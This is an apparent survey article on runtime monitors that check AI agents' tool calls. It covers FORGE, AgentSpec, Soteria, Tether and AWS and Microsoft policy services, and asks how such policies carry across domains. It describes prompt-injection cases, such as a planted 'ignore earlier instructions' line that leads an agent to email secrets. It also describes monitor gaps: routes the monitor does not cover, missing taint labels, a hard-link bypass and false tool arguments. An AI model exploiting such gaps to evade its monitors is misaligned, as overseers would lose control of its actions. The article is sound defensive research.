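# Transferring runtime policy enforcement for AI agent actions between application domains

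## What runtime policy enforcement is, and what changes between domains

Runtime policy enforcement controls an AI agent by checking each action it proposes before the action takes effect. A separate program, the runtime monitor, allows or blocks each action according to a policy (for instance, that money may go only to known counterparties). Developers usually build such a system for one kind of work. An organisation that has one for its banking agent may want the same protection for an agent that posts in a team chat. It must find out which parts of the system it can keep, which it must rebuild, and how much of its earlier checking of the system it must repeat.

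A tool-using agent is a large language model with access to functions in other software, such as reading a mailbox, booking a flight or moving money. The model itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that turns this text into action. The model receives definitions of the available tools and emits a structured request, the host program executes the request, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next step. The request is known as a tool call and consists of a function name, such as send_money, and its arguments, such as an account number and an amount. A trace is the ordered record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

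Tool results often contain text that outsiders wrote. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email or a web page, and a model that reads it may follow it as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection, and telling the model to be careful is a weak defence. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, prompted a GPT-4.1-mini agent not to leak data and then had it summarise a document with a planted instruction. In all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. With a monitor in place, it did so in none. Five trials with one small model are too few to estimate rates, but the monitor clearly works differently from the prompt, because it doesn't leave the decision to the model.

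### One intercepted call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an external vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a line telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file, and proposes a call to send_email.

In FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, a thin layer of code around the agent suspends this call. The monitor collects facts about the call: the tool and its arguments, the identity on whose authority the agent is acting, and the earlier events that may have influenced it. It then evaluates the policy against those facts. If any rule denies the call, the monitor blocks it, even if another rule would allow it. If no rule applies, the monitor follows a default set by the operator. In the example, the monitor denies the email because it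 goes outside the organisation and depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. It would allow the same call if the agent had read only public material. The monitor doesn't need to determine why the agent proposed the email.

In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an agent whose action is denied receives an error that names the rule and the policy sentence behind it, so it can choose another course, such as asking the user for the missing confirmation. The monitor accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot establish that "the user has approved this transfer" by asserting it. A confirmation covers only one attempt, so if a confirmed change fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying.

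*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and others, uses a somewhat different procedure. The monitor first computes the state that a tool call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards it and blocks the call. Otherwise, the tool runs and the new state becomes the current one. This procedure requires an accurate model of what each tool does, and that model is specific to a particular set of tools.

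### From the reference monitor to agent monitors

The design is much older than language models. Solko-Breslin and colleagues trace it to the reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972, and to Schneider's 2000 account of execution monitoring. A reference monitor sits between programs and the resources they use. It must check every access (complete mediation), programs must be unable to bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to verify. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by requiring a separate decision for each tool call. A credential issued at the start of a session does not establish whether each later action is permissible.

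*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, from 2024, describes an early, simple version for agents, in which an analyzer checks the agent's current state against security rules before each action and raises an error if the action would break one. The 2026 systems track and automate more. FORGE records which earlier events may have influenced a call. The Google DeepMind work handles uncertain facts, such as a classifier's estimate that a file contains personal data. NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into candidate rules, but does not use the model for checking. Each system needs its own rule language, and these languages differ in what they can express.

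In an operating system, a file means much the same to every program that opens it, so one monitor can guard files for all of them. Agents have no comparable set of shared operations. A bank's send_money and a chat application's send_message take different arguments and do different damage, so a rule about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### A payment rule, and the trouble with moving it

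One rule that illustrates the difficulty is that an agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. Yu and colleagues enforce a rule of this kind in a simulated bank. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar rule, which raises an alarm at any transfer to a payee who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data.

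Two banking runs illustrate the need for such a rule. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number as a past counterparty, and the money goes there. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted request to "pay the March difference", the lookup returns the same history, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in the email. Nobody could tell from the transfer alone which run was attacked. The runs differ in provenance, meaning whether a value in a tool call came from the user, a database lookup or an untrusted email.

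In a team messaging application, the rule's term "recipient" could mean several things. For a direct message, it might be the person who gets the message. For a channel post, it might be the channel or everyone in it, including people who join later. When the agent invites a newcomer, the recipient is presumably the invited email address.

"History" is no easier. A bank's ledger lists transfers that took place. Kekatos and colleagues count anyone who has ever paid the user as known, so an outsider can become known, but only by making an actual payment. A chat log, by contrast, contains whatever people typed. The designer could instead use the directory of members or the people the user has written to before. For email in an office suite, Kekatos and colleagues used structured entries such as contacts, meeting participants and senders, and ignored names in running text.

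Two tasks from a standard test bed show why these choices matter. In one, the user asks the agent to invite Dora and says that her address is on her website. The payment rule treats web pages as untrusted sources, so applying it strictly would block this legitimate request. In the other, an attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. If Alice is a colleague whom the user often writes to, a check on recipients would let the message through, because the harm is in its content.

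### Four parts of an enforcement system

Dividing an enforcement system into an engine, a specification, bindings and assumptions helps organize the studies. No experiment has established this division, and real systems do not always follow it. The guesses below about which parts still work in a new domain are provisional.

The engine, the program that evaluates rules, looks like the safest part to carry over, though it can lack something the new work needs, such as a way to express that consent expires after a day. Kekatos and colleagues regard engines as interchangeable if they support the same class of formulas, and Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on email, customer service and a system for monitoring drug safety. *Agentao* (2026) aims to provide one runtime for different applications, with a permission policy for each task. It illustrates this design with support tickets and data analysis,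 but does not establish how much protection a policy retains when moved.

The specification is the policy written in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can decide whether a trace obeys it. It is built from predicates, which are named conditions, such as "the recipient is known", that the monitor evaluates as true or false. The form of a rule may well transfer to a new domain, since "no irreversible action without prior approval" makes sense in both a bank and a chat. The content is less likely to transfer, because a norm about counterparties comes from banking practice and somebody has to decide what the messaging equivalent should be.

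Bindings connect the rule's general terms to the tools and arguments of one domain. In a bank, "recipient" might point to the recipient argument of send_money. A chat tool may have no argument of that name, in which case a prohibition that reads it may never fire, and to an operator this looks the same as having no violations. Bindings will almost certainly need rebuilding for a new domain. They are not fully separate from the specification, though. In NOMOS, a person prepares the vocabulary of predicates once per domain, along with tables of which arguments each predicate reads and which tools can satisfy it. "Known recipient" is therefore partly a general idea and partly a fact about one set of tools.

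The remaining assumptions concern the tools and environment. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never executes, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it has an outside effect and the facts it receives describe events accurately. Other assumptions concern the tool contract, which states what must hold before a tool is called and what the tool guarantees afterwards. Success in the bank is not evidence that any of these assumptions hold in the chat application, so they need to be checked again there. Scheduled messages, for example, might leave by a route that the monitor does not cover.

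A pre-verified policy is one that its developers checked before deployment, using a proof, solver or structural test, and only for stated properties. Re-verification means repeating the checks on the policy, its bindings and its assumptions after the domain changes.

### The test beds

A domain here is one application setting, consisting of its tools, written policy, data, environment, and pattern of interaction with the user. Much of the experimental evidence comes from two families of simulated domains.

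*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests resistance to prompt injection with four suites of tasks in simulated applications. It places attackers' instructions where untrusted text would naturally occur, such as in web pages and emails. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite gave 629 attack cases. By 2026 the number had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the environment's state to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because a planted instruction might hijack the judge too.

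τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers under a written policy. In the version that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, released, a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow a policy document while it reads and changes a database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. A monitor that covers only the agent's calls has no control over that switch.

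| Domain | Agent's tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill stored in a file |
| AgentDojo slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Invite a new member |
| AgentDojo travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Reserve a hotel |
| AgentDojo workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | Summarise the day's appointments |
| τ²-bench retail | 13 | 115 | none | Return or exchange an item |
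| τ²-bench airline | 12 | 50 | none | Change or cancel a booking |
| τ²-bench telecom | 13, plus 30 for the customer | 114 | none | Restore mobile data |

AgentDojo comes without a written policy, so anyone testing a policy monitor on it has to write one, possibly with the known attacks in mind. It also gives the user only one message, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues counted exactly one user message in each of 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs, compared with an average of about seven in τ-bench. In 52.5% of the τ-bench runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A rule that requires the user to approve a proposed action can therefore work in τ-bench but not in AgentDojo, where the user has no turn in which to approve it.

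τ-bench scores a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and a passing run may still have broken the policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation. In many tasks the right response is to refuse the request, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies these as the cases where scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour part ways. Versions matter as well. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, revised it as τ³-bench in 2026, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, while the airline and retail policy files stayed identical to the byte. Scores from before and after are not directly comparable even though the policy is the same.

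### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts scored as reaching the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo, each attempt pairs a user task with an attacker goal. The rate can be low because the monitor blocked the harmful call or because the agent never made it. Yu and colleagues credit their monitor only when it blocked the call.

A monitor that blocks every call would also bring the attack success rate to zero, so researchers report that rate with benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the same measure for runs with a planted instruction.

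For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. It is estimated for each task as the fraction of all possible sets of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded, then averaged over tasks. A customer-service agent that succeeds most of the time can score quite poorly on this measure. If it succeeds in three of five runs of a task, it scores 0.6 on that task for k = 1 but 0.3 for k = 2.

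The benign firing rate is the share of legitimate recorded runs in which the policy would have raised an alarm. It is calculated by replaying old traces through a monitor, without running an agent. Kekatos and colleagues treat it as a proxy for lost utility, not a measurement of it. A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking the user, finding another route or giving up, and a recording cannot show which it would do.

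## Languages for writing policies that a monitor can check

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies into four classes by the information a monitor needs to check them. Some policies can be checked from the agent's proposed call alone. Others depend on data from earlier in the trace, on elapsed time, or on the meaning of free text. A policy's class limits which languages can express it. For example, a rule about earlier events needs a language that can refer to them.

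| Class | Example | What the monitor needs | Can a formal monitor decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-local | Block transfers above a set amount | The proposed call | Yes |
| Relational history | Pay only an account that an earlier lookup returned | Data from earlier in the trace | Yes, if the trace holds the data |
| Metric history | Act only within 24 hours of the user's consent | Earlier data and reliable times | Yes, if the trace holds both |
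| Content-semantic | Send no threatening messages | The meaning of the text | No |

A formal monitor evaluates rules with exact semantics. When the agent sends the threatening message, the monitor can detect that something is being sent and to whom, but it can't judge the words. A designer can pass the text to a classifier and let the rule use the classifier's answer, but the monitor then applies the rule exactly to an answer that may be wrong. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy language built around such classifiers and openly acknowledges this limitation. If a detector gives a real attack a risk score of 0.05, the log will show that the monitor followed its rules when it let the attack through.

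Moving between domains can also change which class of policy is needed. The bank's payment rule is relational, but stopping the phishing link to Alice requires a content-semantic rule, so even a faithful copy of the bank's rule would miss the link.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules that intervene when a given event occurs under given conditions. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but the agent might later pay a different Bob.

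```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a proposed transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds when the payee is not a family member. If all of a rule's conditions hold, AgentSpec carries out the response, which here is to ask the user. The other standard responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

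The rule is short because most of its logic is in is_to_family_member, a Python function that a developer or a language model has to write and that must establish who counts as family. In Wang and colleagues' implementation, the function receives the user's request and the whole run so far, so a developer can program a check on history into it. AgentSpec itself has no notation for such a check, though, and Kekatos and colleagues group it with the languages that inspect only the pending call. Someone who wants to reuse the rule has to read the Python to find out what it depends on.

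Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that runs Python code, an agent that controls a robot arm, and a car driven by the Apollo software.

| Agent | Trigger in an example rule | Condition | Response | Result with hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Running a program | It fetches from an unlisted site and outputs the content | Ask the user | Flagged 333 of 422 proposed programs |
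| Robot arm | Pouring | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet | Stop | No hazardous task completed |
| Car | Any change of state | A vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead | Adjust following and yielding distances | Full compliance in eight scenarios |

The code experiment used 25 categories of risky request with 30 cases each. By Wang and colleagues' counts, the agent proposed to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 79% of those programs. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the request called for. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, which is presumably the basis for the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Acting as the user, the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

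For the robot arm, the rate of hazardous completions fell to zero in all ten categories of danger, from as high as 79% for breaking and dropping things. The agent still completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62%. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average for both the code and robot agents, while a run lasted about 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the robot agent.

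Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for the code and robot agents, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules caught 87.26% of the remaining risky code cases. For driving, they gave it no example cases, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

For the robot arm, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked tasks that were risky, and recall means the share of risky tasks that the rules blocked. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it recall. The generated rules missed either about 4% or about 29% of the risky tasks, depending on which description is right.

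Most of the model's mistakes were in the conditions. To protect configuration files, it listed only the files and directories in its examples. It didn't identify a kettle full of wine as something to keep off a stove burner. Given a vague instruction to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

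All three agents used the same rule grammar, general events (such as a proposed action or the end of a task) and standard responses. The code and robot agents could also share the code that connects AgentSpec to LangChain, a common framework for building agents. But each kind of work needed its own events, conditions and functions. For driving, Wang and colleagues took the rules, predicates and special responses from earlier research on autonomous vehicles. They wrote their own for the other two agents.

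They report no rule that ran in more than one domain. They call their rules general in the sense that one rule covers many cases of the same kind of work. The rule about pouring, for instance, prevented 96 hazardous scenarios by itself. The experiments support the claim that the language suits very different agents, but they don't show whether a policy written for one agent would protect another.

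### Soteria: formulas over the trace

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules that refer to earlier calls explicitly. Each policy specification is a first-order formula over the trace, meaning a statement built from phrases such as "for every call" and "there exists a call". An airline policy, for example, requires the agent to check before cancelling a reservation that the customer has not already flown any part of it. With slightly simplified names, the formula is:

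```
∀ c : Cancel.  ∃ d : NoFlown.
    d ≺ c  ∧  d.reservation = c.reservation  ∧  d.result = true
```

The formula requires that, for every cancellation *c*, an earlier check *d* of the same reservation confirmed that no flight had been flown. If the reservations did not have to match, the agent could check one reservation and cancel another. The check's result must also be true, because otherwise the agent could still cancel after a check that found a flown flight.

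Another formula requires the refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. He and colleagues give this relation its own symbol, so a reader can see from the rule that provenance matters. To check the airline's 24-hour cancellation window, their example plan calls a tool that computes the hours since booking.

Before each call, Soteria's monitor adds the call to the trace so far and evaluates the formulas on the extended trace. It also checks the tool's contract, which for a payment tool might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. If a tool's output breaks its contract, the monitor aborts the run, because the monitor's model of the tool was wrong.

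A language model drafts the formulas and contracts from the policy document and the tool descriptions. The researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. They check coverage only for rules about calls that change something, and only where the trace of tool calls is enough to enforce the rule. The set works for every task in the same domain, but its formulas name airline tools, so a shop needs its own set.

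On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, all runs with Soteria conformed to the specifications, while other methods reached at most 93%. Full conformance is more or less expected, since the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula. This result does not show whether any policy clauses were left unformalised. Soteria also verifies the agent's plan in advance, which helps the agent find a permitted course of action after a refusal.

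### FORGE: Datalog over a graph of events

A trace places events in order, but an earlier event did not necessarily influence a later one. This matters most when several agents work at once. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues therefore build a graph in which an arrow runs from each event to later events that may depend on it. They write policies in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. Part of their policy against leaking data reads:

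```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the definition of Tainted refers to itself, taint can spread through any number of steps, such as from a vendor's document to whatever the agent writes after reading it, and then to the resulting email. Similar rules spread HasSecret from sensitive files. Datalog evaluation always ends with a definite answer, which is essential when a call has to wait for that answer.

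The monitor treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a policy can block too much or too little when it moves to an application that doesn't record the facts it depends on. A rule that denies protected calls without a recorded approval will block all of them in an application that never records approvals, though users would notice that quickly. If a company moves the rule against leaks to a chat application where nobody labels web pages as untrusted input, nothing becomes tainted and the rule never blocks a message.

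Within a single agent, the graph is conservative. FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on every message in the history the model received, because an outside observer can't tell which messages influenced it. Once that history contains an untrusted document and a secret file, the rule blocks every later external email, even unrelated ones.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such caution by running two policies on the same engine. One, from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the context. Their own policy applies to individual calls and arguments, and checks whether the user requested the action and where the destination or target came from. They ran both on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, alongside a built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

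| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request alone | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With a tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| With the FIDES policy in FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With the argument-level policy in FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two FORGE policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the argument-level one let the agent complete nearly twice as many legitimate tasks. Reusing a good engine therefore does little to ensure good results if the policy has to change. Even the better policy lowered benign utility by about 21 percentage points. The tool filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request, lowered it by about half as much but let more attacks through. These figures are averages over all four AgentDojo domains, so they do not measure how well rules written for banking would work in Slack.

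In customer service, blocking tool calls tended to help the agents. With the monitor, average task success across three models on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which the monitor blocked at least one call. The monitor returns a reason when it blocks a call, so the agent can correct itself and try again. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the monitor than without it.

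The airline and retail systems used the same engine but needed different rules and different sources of facts. The airline rules draw on the conversation, such as the customer's reason for cancelling. The retail rules depend on the state of each order, including the original payment method. The drug-safety rules concern approval to query a database of drug labels. Agents in that system made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without the monitor and none with it, and their answers were correct in every run in both conditions.

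### Cedar and Rego

Companies already use Cedar and Rego to control access to ordinary software. Cedar comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Rego is the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. A Cedar rule decides whether a principal, such as a logged-in user, may perform an action on a resource. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule for refunds, shortened here:

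```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

In an example from AWS, one Cedar rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

The 90-day rule depends on elapsed time but doesn't consult any history. It reads the order date from an argument of the tool call, and AWS notes in the same post that the language model supplies such arguments. A model that gave a false date could therefore obtain a refund for an order that is too old, unless the refund tool checks the date itself. Soteria addresses this kind of problem by requiring that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup. Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations, which makes its policies fast to evaluate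 and easier to analyse before use, but also prevents them from searching the trace for that lookup.

Rego works on whatever structured data the host program provides. A rule against emailing outsiders might look like this, with example.com standing for the organisation:

```
deny if not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.com")
```

Palumbo and colleagues regard both languages as designed for decisions about identity, group membership and resource attributes, with little or no memory of earlier events. Microsoft similarly objects that neither language models the agent's cycle of steps. Both critics are promoting their own systems, but their objections seem fair. A developer can work around the problem by having the host determine whether a recipient is known and pass the answer to the rule as a field. This makes the rule trivial, but it moves the part most likely to break in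 a new domain into the host's code, much as AgentSpec moves it into Python functions.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's systems

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* standardises the link between a host program and a policy engine. Microsoft announced it in June 2026, and its documentation still labels it a public preview. A manifest file sets out which policies apply at which of eight points in a run, including before and after each call to the model or to a tool. At each point, the host submits a snapshot of the situation. The system passes this to a Rego or Cedar policy and returns a verdict: allow, warn, deny, refer the action to an approver, or alter the content, for example by redacting it. The host must then carry out the verdict. An error during processing counts as a denial.

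The system stores nothing that could affect later verdicts, but Microsoft's motivating example depends on history. Slack access that is fine for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The host must therefore record what the agent has read and include it in the snapshot. If the host leaves this out, the policy may evaluate without error and allow the post, so a rule that denies actions when evaluation fails would not block it.

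AWS puts its monitor at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview of this service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release the following March. Once an administrator attaches a policy to a gateway, the gateway blocks every call that the policy does not permit. It also hides tools that the policy would never allow, so the agent doesn't try to use them. The gateway cannot control a tool that the agent can reach by another route.

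Administrators can write Cedar directly or describe a rule in ordinary language for a model to translate. The service builds a schema from the tool descriptions and checks that each translated policy refers only to tools and parameters that exist. That check should catch a payment rule that reads an argument the chat tool lacks, but it can't confirm that an argument with the right name has the right meaning. AWS claims its automated checks make the translations significantly more accurate, but the post gives no measurements.

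Since June 2026, users of AWS's AgentCore Policy have been able to combine Cedar rules with Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content checks, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). Policies can therefore depend on judgements about free text, which may be wrong. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS announced one service that gives each agent its own verifiable identity and another, Greenlight, for governing what agents do.

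Greenlight is still in preview, and the evidence for it so far consists of AWS's description and one customer's plans. HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* (2026), a summary of Korean news agency coverage, describes it as using automated reasoning to verify compliance with business rules, such as a ban on unapproved transfers, and enforcing them outside the agent. Delta Air Lines plans to use it for rebooking, where the rules include keeping a family on the same flight. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta helped develop the service and that its agents currently work under human supervision.

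### Portability between hosts and between domains

When vendors call a policy system portable, they usually mean that it works with different host frameworks (the software that runs the agent). A Microsoft manager quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* calls the company's Agent Governance Toolkit "framework-agnostic from day one". The toolkit connects to LangChain, CrewAI and Google's agent framework, and Microsoft has since made the Agent Control Specification the toolkit's policy layer. Microsoft demonstrates portability by loading one manifest into a Python program and a Node program, both of which then block an email to an outsider. The demonstration comes from the vendor, but the result is plausible because both programs call the same engine.

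Chen and colleagues compile one policy source for two agent frameworks, for gateways to tools and other agents, and for network configuration. Changing a threshold in the source updates all of these targets at the next compilation. The translation is incomplete even between hosts, because four constructs of their language don't map cleanly to either agent framework.

None of these demonstrations moves a policy to a new domain. In Microsoft's example, both programs propose the same call to `send_email`, with the same `to` argument and the same definition of an outsider. If the company moved the policy to team chat, it could keep the engine, the eight checkpoints and the set of verdicts. Someone would still have to replace the tool's entry in the manifest, decide whether a channel with two guests counts as external, and make the host look up who is in the channel before each post.

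## What verification before deployment proves

A policy with exact semantics can still contradict itself, leave cases uncovered or misstate the document it came from. Developers can look for these faults before an agent runs and may then call the policy verified.

"Verification" can refer to checking any of three claims. Suppose a shop's written policy tells its agent to identify the customer before changing an order. The first claim is that the rule can function, meaning that some sequence of calls satisfies it and it blocks some calls but not all. The second is that the rules imply an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout every run, such as "no order changes before identification". The third is that the rules mean what the written policy means, for instance that looking up an email address is what the shop counts as identification. The second claim can hold without the first,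 because a rule that blocks every call implies the invariant but prevents the agent from doing any work.

### Tether: an invariant over traces of any length

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest guarantee here, with a monitor for agents that run shell commands. A shell command's effects can't be determined from its arguments, since a Python script may open any file or contact any site. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It translates these calls into eleven kinds of abstract actions, such as read, copy and uploadNet. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes. Otherwise it discards the changes.

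The proof concerns these abstract actions. Tether keeps a state made up of the agent's privilege level, a label on each file or network address, and a label for everything the agent has read so far, known as its taint. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Each action changes the state by a fixed formula. In simplified form, with ⊔ for the higher of two labels:

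```
read(r):          taint     becomes  taint ⊔ label(r)
copy(s, d):       label(d)  becomes  label(s) ⊔ label of d's folder
uploadNet(s, h):  no change
```

Suppose the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor allows only the first because the copy raised the report's label. Labels move with every copy, so one rule works however many temporary files the agent uses in between.

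For a given policy and a definition of a bad state, the theorem has this form:

```
for every finite trace a:   not Bad(state after running a under the policy)
```

The proof is by induction on the trace, and the main step of one case is short enough to do by hand. The invariant is that an agent's taint never rises to Secret if it starts at Sensitive or below. If the taint is at most Sensitive after some number of actions, it is still at most Sensitive after the next one. Only reading a resource or receiving network data can change the taint, and the policy allows either only when the source's label is Sensitive or below. The new taint is the higher of the old taint and the source's label, so it is also at most Sensitive. A denied action changes nothing. The invariant therefore holds after any number of actions. The full theorem adds that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches the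 agent, which also requires showing that the labels remain correct as data moves.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. One is that the agent cannot raise its privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data, and another is that secret data never leaves the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, but the proof assistant Lean checks every step. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a trace that reaches a bad state, and it may run out of budget before finding one.

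They also proved properties of the policy language itself that hold for any set of labels. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot undo another rule's denial. These guarantees come from the engine and hold in any domain the language can describe, whereas the seven invariants depend on the 24 rules.

All of this assumes that the operating system, tracing layer, network proxy and Lean work correctly, and that the translation from system calls to abstract actions misses nothing relevant. Sistla and colleagues call this translation the semantic contract, and they test it but do not prove it. In one test, a program generates a flow of data between files, picks a random way to carry out each step, runs the resulting script, and checks that the monitor reaches the same decision as it would for the intended actions. In another, an adversarial agent tries to get past the monitor on ten tasks.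 Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. A proof about abstract actions could not have revealed it, because the missing action never entered the trace.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 benign runs. These figures include only runs in which Tether can model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark traces, so the result is not a test on unseen attacks. Tether did reuse the same rules across 88 system-administration containers and ten software production environments, with only the labels and the lists of files and hosts changing between tasks. Since the theorem holds for every initial assignment of labels, relabelling files does not require a new proof. But all these environments run Linux, where reading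 a file means much the same everywhere, and Sistla and colleagues report no experiment outside the terminal.

### Soteria: a proof about one plan

Soteria (He et al.) checks a plan before the agent carries it out. A language model writes the plan as a graph. The nodes are stages, and the edges are steps such as tool calls, some of which have conditions. A plan to cancel a reservation might look up the booking, compute the hours since it was made, cancel if 24 hours or less have passed, and otherwise refuse. Soteria translates the plan into logical conditions for Dafny, an automated program verifier.

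At each stage, Soteria keeps a formula that describes everything known at that point. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, which is the part of its contract that says what the call guarantees. Before the next call, Dafny has to prove that the known facts imply that tool's precondition:

```
known facts  ∧  condition on this branch   ⇒   precondition of the tool
```

Dafny also checks that the plan cannot get stuck. Every stage must be reachable and have at least one open exit. The cancellation plan passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have had no open exit for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

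To check the plan against the policy, Soteria adds an imaginary log that records the order, arguments and results of the tool calls, and where each value came from. Dafny must prove that every path through the plan satisfies every policy formula on this log. The cancellation plan fails because it never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model then receives the diagnosis and tries again before any tool has run.

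Plan verification can also cover actions the agent must take later. In one set of tasks, the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks only the write can't determine whether the agent will read the file later. Dafny can reject any plan in which a path ends successfully without that read.

The model gets up to eight retries. It can build its plan from ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, which He and colleagues verify separately. The proof of the full plan treats each sub-plan as a tool with a contract. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 airline plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes every check, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one. The agent may also depart from a verified plan, so Soteria still needs its runtime monitor. With the monitor off, verifying plans raised the share of GPT-5.4-mini's airline runs that obeyed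 the rules only from 74% to 80%.

The proof depends on the tools' contracts being accurate, because it uses no other information about the tools. If the contract for a cancellation tool says that the reservation will be cancelled, but the tool only files a request that staff may reject, Dafny will still prove the plan correct, even though running it may leave the reservation in place.

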